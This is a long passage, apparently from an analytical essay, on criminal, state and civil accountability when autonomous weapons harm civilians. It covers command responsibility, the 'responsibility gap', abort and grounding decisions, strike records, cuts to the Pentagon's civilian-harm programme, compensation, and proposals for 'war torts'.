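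The people who program and operate the weapon can still be subordinates. If an operator deliberately sends it to attack civilians, the usual rules determine whether the operator's commander is also guilty. It may be hard to tell which of many operators or programmers was responsible, but Heller points out that prosecutors do not always have to identify the individual. In the case against the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, an international tribunal held that it was enough to show that the criminals belonged to a unit under the superior's control.

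That largely solves the problem of finding the superior when an unidentified person has committed a crime, but it does not help if the weapon kills civilians and nobody intended or foresaw the deaths.

### What the commander knew at launch

A commander can be directly liable even if no subordinate committed a crime, but this liability depends on the commander's state of mind. Suppose four commanders each launch a weapon that destroys a civilian bus.

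| What the commander knew or intended | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Set the weapon to attack buses | Guilty, because the commander meant to hit civilians |
| Knew it could not tell buses from troop carriers, and that buses filled the road | Probably guilty, because the commander knew it would hit civilians "in the ordinary course of events" |
| Knew of a serious risk to buses and had no good military reason to take it | Probably not guilty under the Rome Statute, but possibly guilty of recklessness under customary law |
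| Had not read the test report that described the fault, and suspected nothing | Not guilty of a war crime |

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. Heller notes that an honest mistake can qualify even if it was grossly negligent.

A commander who should have known that soldiers were about to murder civilians can be guilty under Article 28, but one who should have known that an autonomous weapon was about to kill the same people usually cannot be, because no subordinate has committed a crime and negligence is not enough for direct liability. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the weapon's error is more like a missile going off course, which the law treats as an accident, or a soldier's decision to kill, in which case someone seems to have escaped responsibility.

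### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the operator of a machine that learns can no longer predict its behaviour, even in principle, and that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machines they cannot sufficiently control.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this problem to weapons. His argument considers three candidates for responsibility after a machine commits what would normally be a war crime:

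1. The programmers may have warned the armed forces that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If they were not negligent, it would be unfair to blame them for choices they could not predict.
2. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon, but did not control which target it chose.
3. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow recognises that armed forces could insist on blaming the officer, but he objects that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher (2017), *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths these weapons cause, so he concludes that using them would be unethical.

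Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that commanders can be held responsible for autonomous weapons they cannot fully predict, because they already answer for soldiers, whom they cannot fully predict either. He cites General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission convicted after the Second World War for atrocities by Japanese troops. Yamashita had argued that he could not have known of all the atrocities or controlled his scattered forces. Cantrell also cites two collisions involving US Navy ships in the western Pacific. The Navy held both captains responsible, although they were not steering, and also forced out more senior commanders.

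The Yamashita case is weak support, because his soldiers had committed crimes and the modern rule takes into account what commanders knew. The collisions are more useful because they show that armed forces can remove a commander for poor training or lax standards without proving a war crime. Removal is less severe than the punishment Sparrow has in mind, but it may be enough to make commanders careful.

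Heller makes a stronger reply. He accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being criminally responsible, but observes that human soldiers do too. A soldier may honestly mistake an ambulance for a tank, or wind may carry a bomb into a neighbourhood, and neither is a war crime. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The responsibility gap is therefore an argument for a ban only if autonomous weapons would cause more such deaths than soldiers do.

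When a soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a court can ask whether the soldier really believed it was a tank. But when a weapon makes the same error, perhaps nobody held any belief about that vehicle, so the court can only examine more general beliefs about the weapon. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, also challenges his comparison between humans and machines. Nobody yet has good figures on whether the machines would make more errors than humans.

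Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes assigning responsibility through the military hierarchy, which already divides it among many people. An officer who chose a search area could answer for that choice, and an official who approved a faulty weapon could answer for the approval. This avoids blaming one person for everything, but each person's share might be too small to count as a crime.

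### Accepting responsibility in advance

A person of sufficiently high standing could also agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, which Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. The prospect of blame might make a general more cautious about approving the weapon. But a criminal court could not convict the general just for volunteering, and punishing someone who did nothing wrong seems to repeat the injustice that worried Sparrow.

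Arkin and colleagues designed a responsibility advisor that requires less of operators, because they accept responsibility only for a particular mission. The designers replied to Matthias that operators could know the ethical rules, which were readable and could not change during a mission. They admitted it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

The signed record could protect the operator as well as help a prosecutor. If the screen displayed a false statement that the weapon could recognise buses, the record would support a defence of honest mistake. Attention would then shift to whoever wrote or approved the statement.

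In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed a fuller document called an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would prepare the military version with lawyers, engineers and other experts before the weapon operates out of contact. They would rehearse the mission in simulations, slowed down for very fast weapons and sped up for very slow ones so that people could follow each decision.

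The directive would describe the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, and the missions it may perform. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the actions the commander has authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons, the data each weapon must record, and when people nearby should intervene. Armed forces could add the abort window and the lost-link default.

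According to Devitt, a signature makes the commander responsible only if the commander was free to refuse, understood the relevant facts and was capable of the task. If superiors hid a known fault to get the signature, the commander would not meet these conditions.

Devitt acknowledges evidence that medical directives often fail to produce the care patients wanted, because illness develops in ways the patients did not foresee. War may be even less predictable. Doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's wishes when the unexpected happens, but nobody can interpret a commander's wishes for a weapon that is out of contact. A patient also decides mainly about their own body, whereas a commander's directive affects people near the target who have not agreed to it. The directive could still make commanders think harder and leave better evidence, but Devitt presents it as a method to develop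 and does not test it.

### Ninety seconds in a command post

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, shows what can happen without such preparation. At 2:47 a.m., an allied force's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, checks with the allied intelligence officer, and approves the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

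The writer, who claims experience of such a room, finds no settled standard in published Australian doctrine for a commander in this position. The article discusses command responsibility, but an officer who personally authorises a strike would mainly face direct liability. The example also does not involve an autonomous weapon, since the software only recommends the target.

The confidence score may be less reassuring than it seems. Devitt explains that it measures how well an object matches the software's model, which may differ from reality. A system might classify an object as a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is only a set of cardboard wheels that an enemy placed as a decoy.

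The Cove suggests five procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the system's recommendation, its confidence, the model used and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. Staff would flag doubtful data. A second person would have to approve riskier strikes, a legal officer would ask five set questions in 30 seconds, and the unit would review each strike afterward. The time limit allows only six seconds for each question and answer, so most of the legal work would have to be done earlier. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

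### Launching a weapon that nobody can recall

A commander who launches a weapon that cannot be aborted can no longer fulfill the duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful. Legal responsibility therefore depends mainly on the decision to launch. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are nearby. Dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air. The soldier has not committed a war crime, because the attack seemed proportionate at launch.

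A long search makes such surprises easier to foresee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that a civilian vehicle will enter the target area and stay there. The chance of this happening is about 0.3 per cent during a 20-second dive, but about 70 per cent during a two-hour search. A commander who knew this could hardly claim to be surprised by a vehicle that arrived in the second hour.

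Devitt would have the commander set conditions for the mission beforehand, and Deveraux also puts most of the human judgment before activation. Neither settles how likely civilian harm must be before the commander has to either choose a weapon whose attack can be aborted or call off the mission.

An abort may also affect the liability of a commander who launches an unlawful attack and then regrets it. Under the Rome Statute, people are not liable for an attempted crime if they completely and voluntarily give it up or prevent its completion. An abort might qualify if the crime requires a death. It is less likely to help with the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, which a court may consider complete at launch.

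### Losing the chance to show mercy

A commander may have a moral reason to stop even a lawful strike. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that killer robots remove a soldier's chance to hold back. Although an enemy soldier has no right to be spared, Leveringhaus thinks the human ability to feel pity and decide not to shoot is worth protecting. Cantrell quotes him as saying that robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target".

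In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, former American soldier Paul Scharre described how his team encountered a little girl whom, as he understood the rules of war, they could have treated as an enemy combatant. They never considered shooting her. Scharre believes a robot programmed only to follow those rules would have fired. Engineers could add a rule against shooting children, but they would have to anticipate every such case.

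Heller replies that most modern killing happens at a distance, where a bomber crew or missile operator has little opportunity for mercy. He also cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spared a German who was enjoying the spring weather and scared him away. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were.

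Heller's reply works well for long-range missiles but less well for Scharre's case, in which the soldiers were close enough to recognise a child. If the supervisor can see the target clearly, a stop override preserves some of the chance Leveringhaus wants to protect. A drone that hunts soldiers after cutting its link removes that chance completely. The objection hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles.

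### When the machine refuses a strike

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a robot refuses to attack a house because it detects children inside. Accepting the refusal would not normally be a war crime, even if fighters in the house later killed the commander's soldiers, because the law does not require anyone to attack. The commander risks committing a war crime by attacking anyway, whether through a permissive override or with another weapon. An honest mistake about the children could still be a defence, but the recorded warning would make it harder to prove. A subordinate who carried out the order could also struggle to defend doing so, because the Rome Statute allows a defence of superior orders only if the subordinate was legally obliged to obey, the subordinate did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

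Like Lin and colleagues, Heller considers machines' refusal of unlawful orders an advantage over human soldiers, but he concedes that machines will sometimes have difficulty telling civilians from fighters.

People can also distrust machines too much. Heller cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a merchant ship in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system that had proved "glitchy". A commander whose governor has given several false warnings may likewise ignore a correct one. One of The Cove's questions for legal officers is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Commanders could use the same question to test a refusal.

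It is still unclear who is responsible for the soldiers' deaths if the refusal was wrong. The engineers may have followed their instructions, and the commander may have acted reasonably in accepting the refusal. This is also a responsibility gap, although the literature focuses much more on machines that wrongly fire.

### Halting a defensive system

Suppose a ship's guns are defending it against missiles, and the commander suspects that one of the objects on the radar is an airliner. If the object is clearly an airliner, the commander must stop the attack on it, because its passengers are not a lawful target even when the ship's crew is in danger.

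Doubt makes the decision much harder. If the object is an airliner, firing will kill 150 people. If it is a missile, holding fire will kill 30 sailors. A commander who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would stop when

p × 150 > (1 − p) × 30,

where p is the probability that the object is an airliner. That means stopping if the probability is above one in six. The law does not use this formula. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, but does not say how much doubt is enough.

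The rules that protect civilians do not cover the crew of a friendly aircraft, so the commander's orders and duty to fellow soldiers matter more in that case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced this kind of choice without knowing that the aircraft was friendly.

The Rome Statute recognises reasonable and proportionate self-defence against imminent and unlawful force. However, taking part in a defensive operation does not by itself excuse a crime, and lawyers could dispute whether an enemy's attack on a warship is unlawful force.

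Heller would have people make as much of the decision as possible before battle, when they have time to reason carefully. A commander could decide in advance which airspace to close, which signs of an airliner should stop the guns, and whether the crew can halt fire at one object while continuing to defend against others. That would make some of these choices less severe, but it would not settle how much danger sailors should accept to protect civilians when the evidence remains uncertain.

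### Grounding a fleet after one doubtful strike

A commander can remove a soldier who shoots the wrong person, but a software fault may affect every copy of a weapon.

Suppose a sound weapon hits a wrong target once in 1,000 strikes, but a faulty software update would raise this to once in 20. Before any accident, the commander thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the update is faulty. One confirmed wrong strike raises it to about 50 per cent:

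(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.51.

Even if the chance that the strike was wrong is only 50 per cent, the probability of a fault is about 26 per cent. If the fleet makes another 40 strikes during the investigation, the commander should expect an average of about 0.55 wrong strikes, compared with 0.04 from a fleet known to be sound.

The doubtful strike also changes the commander's legal position. Heller argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably, especially if it had violated the law of war. But in this example, the estimated chance of error in each later strike is only about 1.4 per cent, far below the near certainty the Rome Statute generally requires. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to rely on recklessness under customary law. Disciplinary rules could set a lower threshold.

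The commander could keep using the fleet for some tasks, such as attacking ships far from civilian traffic, but suspend it near towns. A partial restriction needs clear instructions and a test that it works, as the standby rule for Patriot launchers showed in 2003.

Grounding the whole fleet is easiest when the armed forces have other weapons to use. If the fleet is protecting a city from drones, grounding it may lead to more civilian deaths than the fault would. The treaties don't specify after how many suspicious strikes a commander must ground a fleet.

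### Answering for an act nobody could stop

Suppose a commander chose a suitable weapon, checked the area and ordered an abort as soon as a bus appeared, but jamming blocked the command. The commander would normally face neither direct liability nor command responsibility because, as the ICRC stresses, superiors have to take only the steps within their power. That could change if the commander had ignored warnings about jamming or approved a default response to lost communications that made a strike on civilians virtually certain.

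Devitt warns against blaming people whose role in a complex system gives them too little knowledge or control to act responsibly. The operator is often the easiest person to identify, even if the causes lie in design, training or procurement. Devitt also wants states to protect commanders from moral injury by not putting them in positions where they lack real choice. Moral injury is the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong.

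In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes taking responsibility for a decision that he did control. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

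He now argues that people should still make the decision to kill in close ground combat, where judging intentions and context matters most. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean. He also thinks AI that pointed out contradictions in the evidence might have helped him in 2009. His experience is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines, because the people and reports he relied on all supported the same wrong conclusion. It is better evidence of what soldiers expect from a leader after a mistake, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

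A commander could take responsibility in the same way for launching an autonomous weapon. Claiming the weapon's later choice of target as a personal decision would be less honest if the commander could neither foresee nor stop it. Armed forces could still require the commander to explain the launch, help the investigation and, if the preparation was poor, give up command. Criminal law does not determine whether that is enough for the victims' families, even with compensation from the state.

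## What can be done after the harm

Nobody can undo a death, but some attacks neither kill nor destroy. If a drone jams a radar instead of blowing it up, its operators can switch off the jammer and the radar will work again. Armed forces could use reversible attacks like this where they trust the weapon's decisions least. After a wrong strike with explosives, they can only repair what is repairable and try to prevent another mistake.

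### Effects an attacker can undo

A drone could search for radars as a Harpy does but carry a jammer instead of a warhead. Other systems could encrypt an enemy's files or help a crew seize a boat. The attacker can reverse each of these effects, but not all of their consequences.

| Effect | How the attacker ends it | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Switches off the transmitter | An emergency call did not get through |
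| Encrypting data | Hands over the key | Patients missed treatment while a hospital had no records |
| Seizing a ship | Returns it | People were hurt during the boarding |
| Short-circuiting a power grid | Stops, and lets engineers clear the lines | People who depended on electrical equipment died |

Temporarily disabling people is riskier still. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sleeping gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and the gas killed more than 100 hostages. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans such gases as a method of warfare.

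Whether to jam or destroy depends partly on how likely the target is to be military. In the off-switch example, a good strike was worth +10 and a bad one −50. Suppose that jamming an enemy radar is worth only +4, because the radar recovers, and that jamming a civilian one by mistake costs 2. If p is the probability that the radar is military, destroying it is better than jamming it only when

10p − 50(1 − p) > 4p − 2(1 − p),

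which means when p is above 89 per cent. Jamming is better than doing nothing when p is above 33 per cent. At 80 per cent, destroying the radar is worth −2 on average and jamming it is worth 2.8.

The weapon's own confidence score is a poor guide to p, so commanders could rely on test results instead. They might let the drone destroy a radar if it rarely made mistakes with that type of radar in that location during tests, and otherwise let it only jam the radar.

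The military disadvantage of reversible attacks is that the enemy keeps its equipment. In May 1999 NATO aircraft dropped conductive fibres on Serbian power installations and blacked out most of the country. Engineers restored much of the supply within about a day, so NATO repeated the attack and later bombed the power system with explosives. A jammer also has to stay within range and keep transmitting, which reveals its position. An enemy that learned where the drones only jam radars, rather than destroy them, could move its radars there.

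The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm sometimes favours the reversible option. If an aircraft only needs to pass a radar safely once, ten minutes of jamming may achieve as much as a missile, so a commander would need a good reason to use the missile near civilians. The missile is easier to justify if the same radar will guide attacks on other aircraft the next day. Commanders may also approve jamming or cyber operations too readily because they think of them as harmless.

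### Stopping the next wrong strike

After a wrong strike, the most urgent task is to keep other copies of the weapon from repeating it. Civil aviation shows what can happen when people wait. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Regulators sent pilots instructions and let the other aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

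A force has to know which weapons share a suspected fault before it can pause them. The fault may lie in a software version, a map, a library of radar signatures or a batch of cameras, and allies may have bought the same parts. The force therefore needs a current list of the software, data and hardware in each weapon, and an officer with the authority to pause weapons in several units on incomplete evidence.

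Weapons in storage are easy to block, but those out of contact will not receive the command. Engineers could deal with this in advance by making permission to attack expire unless someone renews it. Suppose ten uncrewed patrol boats are out of contact, each attacks once every ten hours on average, and a faulty update makes one attack in 20 go wrong. If permission lasts 24 hours, the boats will have 12 hours left on average when the fault comes to light, and will make about

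10 × (12 / 10) × (1 / 20) = 0.6

wrong attacks. If permission lasts six hours, the figure falls to 0.15. But an enemy who could jam the boats for six hours would then disarm them all.

Before the pause ends, engineers have to show that they have fixed the fault. If a weapon makes an error with probability e in each test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of one in 20 or higher with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need 59 tests without an error. To show with the same confidence that the weapon errs less than once in 1,000 attacks, they need about 3,000. They could run many of these in simulation, but the results would mean little if the simulation left out whatever caused the wrong strike. Going back to an older software version is quicker, but it brings back any faults that the update corrected.

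### Reaching the wounded

Survivors may need help within minutes. Customary law requires each side, whenever circumstances permit, to take all possible measures without delay to search for the wounded, including civilians. A force that attacks with drones may have nobody within a hundred kilometres of the site, but it can send a piloted drone to look for survivors and tell local medical services or the Red Cross where to go.

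The force that deployed the weapon should also close the area to its own autonomous weapons at once. Rescuers tend to arrive in groups of vehicles, and a weapon that has just mistaken a bus for a troop carrier might mistake them for reinforcements.

All of this depends on someone knowing that the weapon has struck, and where. If a drone has cut its link, its users may know only the area and hours of its search. Before launching the drone, they could plan a second flight over the area to look for people they have hurt. That flight might still arrive too late for those with serious injuries.

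### Which records would explain the strike

Investigators have to work out whether the machine, the operator or the commander erred, and different records bear on each possibility.

| Possible source of the error | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Raw images or signals, compared with another view of the same scene |
| Target recognition | The same raw data, the exact software version, and the software's conclusion |
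| Constraints | The list of rules in force, any that people had lifted, and the governor's result for each |
| Operator | What the screen displayed and when, and each command the operator gave |
| Radio link | When the console sent each command and when the weapon received it |
| Commander | The orders, search area, intelligence, and test reports the commander had seen |

Suppose the records from a 20-second dive show that a bus appeared on the operator's screen 13 seconds before impact, and that the operator pressed stop eight seconds later, five seconds before impact. This munition must receive the command at least six seconds before impact, so the operator acted too late. But the weapon's planners had allowed 11 seconds for the operator to respond. A fair report would also examine why they approved an abort procedure that took so long, and why the onboard software had not detected the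 bus. If the clocks on the console and the munition differed by a second, the operator might not have been late.

Engineers can replay a strike if they have the raw data and the software version that was running at the time, so a force that updates its weapons every week has to keep the old versions. If the software classified a bus as a troop carrier and does so again in the replay, engineers can alter the image piece by piece to find out what caused the error. A replay can reproduce a learned model's mistake without fully explaining it.

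The weapon may destroy the records on impact. Its launcher can keep copies of the software, settings and constraints, because they existed before launch, but not of what the weapon detected afterward. A munition with a good video link could send its last images in a fraction of a second. If jamming limits the link to 100 bits per second, a 100-byte message with the time, place, target type and confidence would take eight seconds, while a 50-kilobyte image would take more than an hour. Drones usually avoid transmitting because it reveals their position, but that matters less when the drone is about to explode.

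Investigators recovered usable data from the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, though they were lucky that its computer survived. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's view that it is impossible to verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike, is therefore too strong as a general rule. The force that launched the weapon will usually hold the best evidence and may not want to share it. The incident repository that a Senate committee proposed would help only if units submitted their original records as well as their conclusions.

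### How the Pentagon assesses civilian harm

The American procedure for assessing civilian harm depends on units knowing what they attacked. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), an assessment team compares a report of civilian harm with the records of American operations around that time and place. If the team finds no operation that could have caused the harm, it may recommend going no further. Otherwise, people who took no part in the operation decide whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. If an autonomous weapon had been out of contact, the team would have to consider every report from the weapon's search area.

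The quality of the evidence varies. After three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, the units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested, and relied instead on intelligence, imagery and public sources. After a 2018 operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq, investigators visited the site, interviewed witnesses and concluded that the operation had killed eight civilians and injured 14. The military also re-examined its video of a 2018 strike in Somalia after civil society groups supplied new information, and found that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. The Pentagon reported both of these findings as updates years after the attacks, so a weapon's records would need to last at least as long.

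The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (June 2026) bars officials from publicly citing as authoritative any casualty figures from groups the United States designates as terrorist, or from governments those groups control. Officials who have no credible figure must say that they cannot provide an assessment. The rule guards against propaganda and does not stop investigators from examining such claims. But where a designated group runs the hospitals and American investigators cannot visit, the Pentagon might not publish any figure.

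### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm more consistently. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Two senior officials then proposed large cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, but parts of the department stopped work on the plan anyway, and the department had fully achieved none of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

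ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) and the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) give the staff numbers.

| | Early 2025 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command, which covers the Middle East | 16 | 1 |
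| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |

The Army also stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm reports that was due to open in October 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted that the database was meant to support three of the nine tasks the law gives the Center. He warned that the Pentagon might now be breaking its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that it needed a plan to ensure compliance.

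*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who said the Center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents. One was the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The AI assistant in the title helps staff analyse information about the civilians in an area. The Department of War said the assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an exercise, but gave no error rate. The assistant might help prevent some wrong strikes, but it is not a substitute for interviewing survivors.

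American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in the three Yemen strikes. In February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. For 2024, the Pentagon reported two civilians killed and two injured (Singh and Ali, 2026). The cuts cannot explain the whole increase, because they were still under way when the strikes took place and the United States was bombing Yemen much more heavily. The cuts affected what happened afterward more directly, because few people remained to investigate.

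In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments. The commanders Hegseth had consulted in early 2025, who had all advised against abolishing the programme, supported the proposal. In late August ProPublica reported that a partial revival could come soon. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

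### Voluntary payments

A government can pay victims without accepting that it broke the law. The United States calls this an ex gratia payment. The Department of War describes these payments as expressions of sympathy that support the mission, not as admissions of wrongdoing or compensation for losses. The department judged payments "not appropriate" for all three Yemen strikes and gave no reasons. According to The Nation (2024), it made one ex gratia payment in 2021 and none in 2022.

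*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) describes the settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, in which the United States agreed after eight years of litigation to pay victims' families $61.8 million. That is about $127 million in today's money, or roughly $440,000 for each of the 290 people killed. Britain has paid £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of about £4,800. In 2026 the Netherlands disclosed that it had apologised and paid compensation for an air strike on a university building in Mosul ten years earlier.

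These sums seem to reflect politics and legal pressure as much as the harm. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the United States offered $6,000 for each death. Iran was able to take the United States to the International Court of Justice, while the families in Kunduz depended mostly on American goodwill.

Voluntary payments have an advantage for victims of autonomous weapons, because nobody has to establish which person or component failed. Thompson and colleagues point out that these payments were meant to supplement legal reparation by also covering lawful strikes. In practice, they are often the only remedy, because armed forces rarely admit to breaking the law.

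### What a state owes under Article 91

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation, "if the case demands", when it violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol. It also makes the party responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it is bound by a very similar rule in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare.

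The people who approve, program and activate an autonomous weapon are usually members of the armed forces, even though the weapon is not. The state therefore cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the machine picked the target. Victims also do not have to show that a particular person had a guilty mind, which a prosecutor would have to show to convict a commander.

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is a useful precedent. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it inferred from the circumstances that Albania must have known about them. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships and ordered it to pay about £844,000. The court allowed Britain to rely more on inference because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. A court could reason similarly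 if an armed force controlled a weapon's records and failed to produce them.

Article 91 still requires a violation. If a force tested its weapon well, chose a sensible search area and took every feasible precaution, an unforeseeable fault might kill the passengers on a bus without a breach of the law. Even when there is a breach, the article names no court where victims can bring a claim. National courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state for what its armed forces did in war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 in a case about German crimes in Italy during the Second World War.

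### Crootof's war torts

In domestic law, a driver who injures someone may have to pay for the harm because it is a tort, or civil wrong, even if the driver committed no crime. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed an equivalent for war. She argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village even though no one acted intentionally or recklessly. Under her proposal, nobody would be guilty of a war crime, but the state would be accountable for a "war tort", a serious violation of the law of war. In 2022 she extended the idea so that states would pay for civilian harm caused by any weapon, even in lawful attacks.

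The 2022 version would fill the gap that Article 91 leaves. Missing records would do less damage to victims' claims, because victims would have to prove whose weapon hurt them but not why it failed. Governments would also have a financial reason to improve their weapons, even when their current weapons met the legal minimum.

States have accepted liability without fault at least once. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a country that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. States may be less willing to accept such liability for autonomous weapons. Falling satellites are rare, and any country might be the next victim. In a war, a strong military power could expect to pay compensation much more often than it received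 it, often to citizens of an enemy whose government might exaggerate their claims.

The Pentagon's refusal to pay compensation for the Yemen strikes supports the objection, because the Pentagon had already accepted that it killed the civilians and had money available for payments. Cost was probably not the main obstacle. At the Iran Air rate, compensation for the 153 deaths would have been about $67 million, less than the estimated $80 million cost of the civilian-harm programme before the cuts. A government may worry more that paying automatically would look like an admission of guilt or set a precedent for a much larger war.

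States might more easily accept war torts that covered only autonomous weapons, because most states have few of them so far. But a government that had to pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons could have a financial reason to choose an artillery barrage, even when an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians. Crootof's wider version avoids this problem but would require much more of states.

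A compensation treaty that binds the major military powers seems unlikely soon. A national scheme is more realistic, because a legislature can require its own armed forces to pay fixed sums for confirmed deaths and injuries without waiting for other countries. But it would not help people harmed by a foreign force whose government refuses to take part. Ukrainians, for example, can record their losses in a Register of Damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register does not pay claims, and Russia has not agreed to fund them.

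### Enforcement when no human was in control

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law has an enforcement gap for weapons that operate unobserved. Once jamming cuts off contact with a drone, people can be held liable only for what they did before launch, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the drone then kills in a way that was unforeseeable. He finds that the Geneva expert group's 2026 text covers human control before and during use but neither closes this gap nor assigns responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. He wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the manufacturers.

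His argument is strongest for criminal law, which depends on individual intent. A state can be responsible without such intent, so an unobserved strike can already lead to a claim if the state failed to test the weapon or limit its search. A treaty could make such failures easier to prove by requiring states to keep specified records and presuming a violation when a state cannot produce them. States might accept that presumption more readily than full liability without fault, because a state with good records could still defend itself.

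Manufacturers have more protection than his proposal would allow. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court rejected the claims, partly because American law bars claims arising from combat. A new liability rule would have to override that protection and distinguish a company that designed the targeting software from one that sold a general-purpose component, such as the Nvidia computers in the Russian drones.

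A military can discipline some people whom a criminal court could not convict. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, a military could similarly discipline an official for approving a weapon that kept no records.
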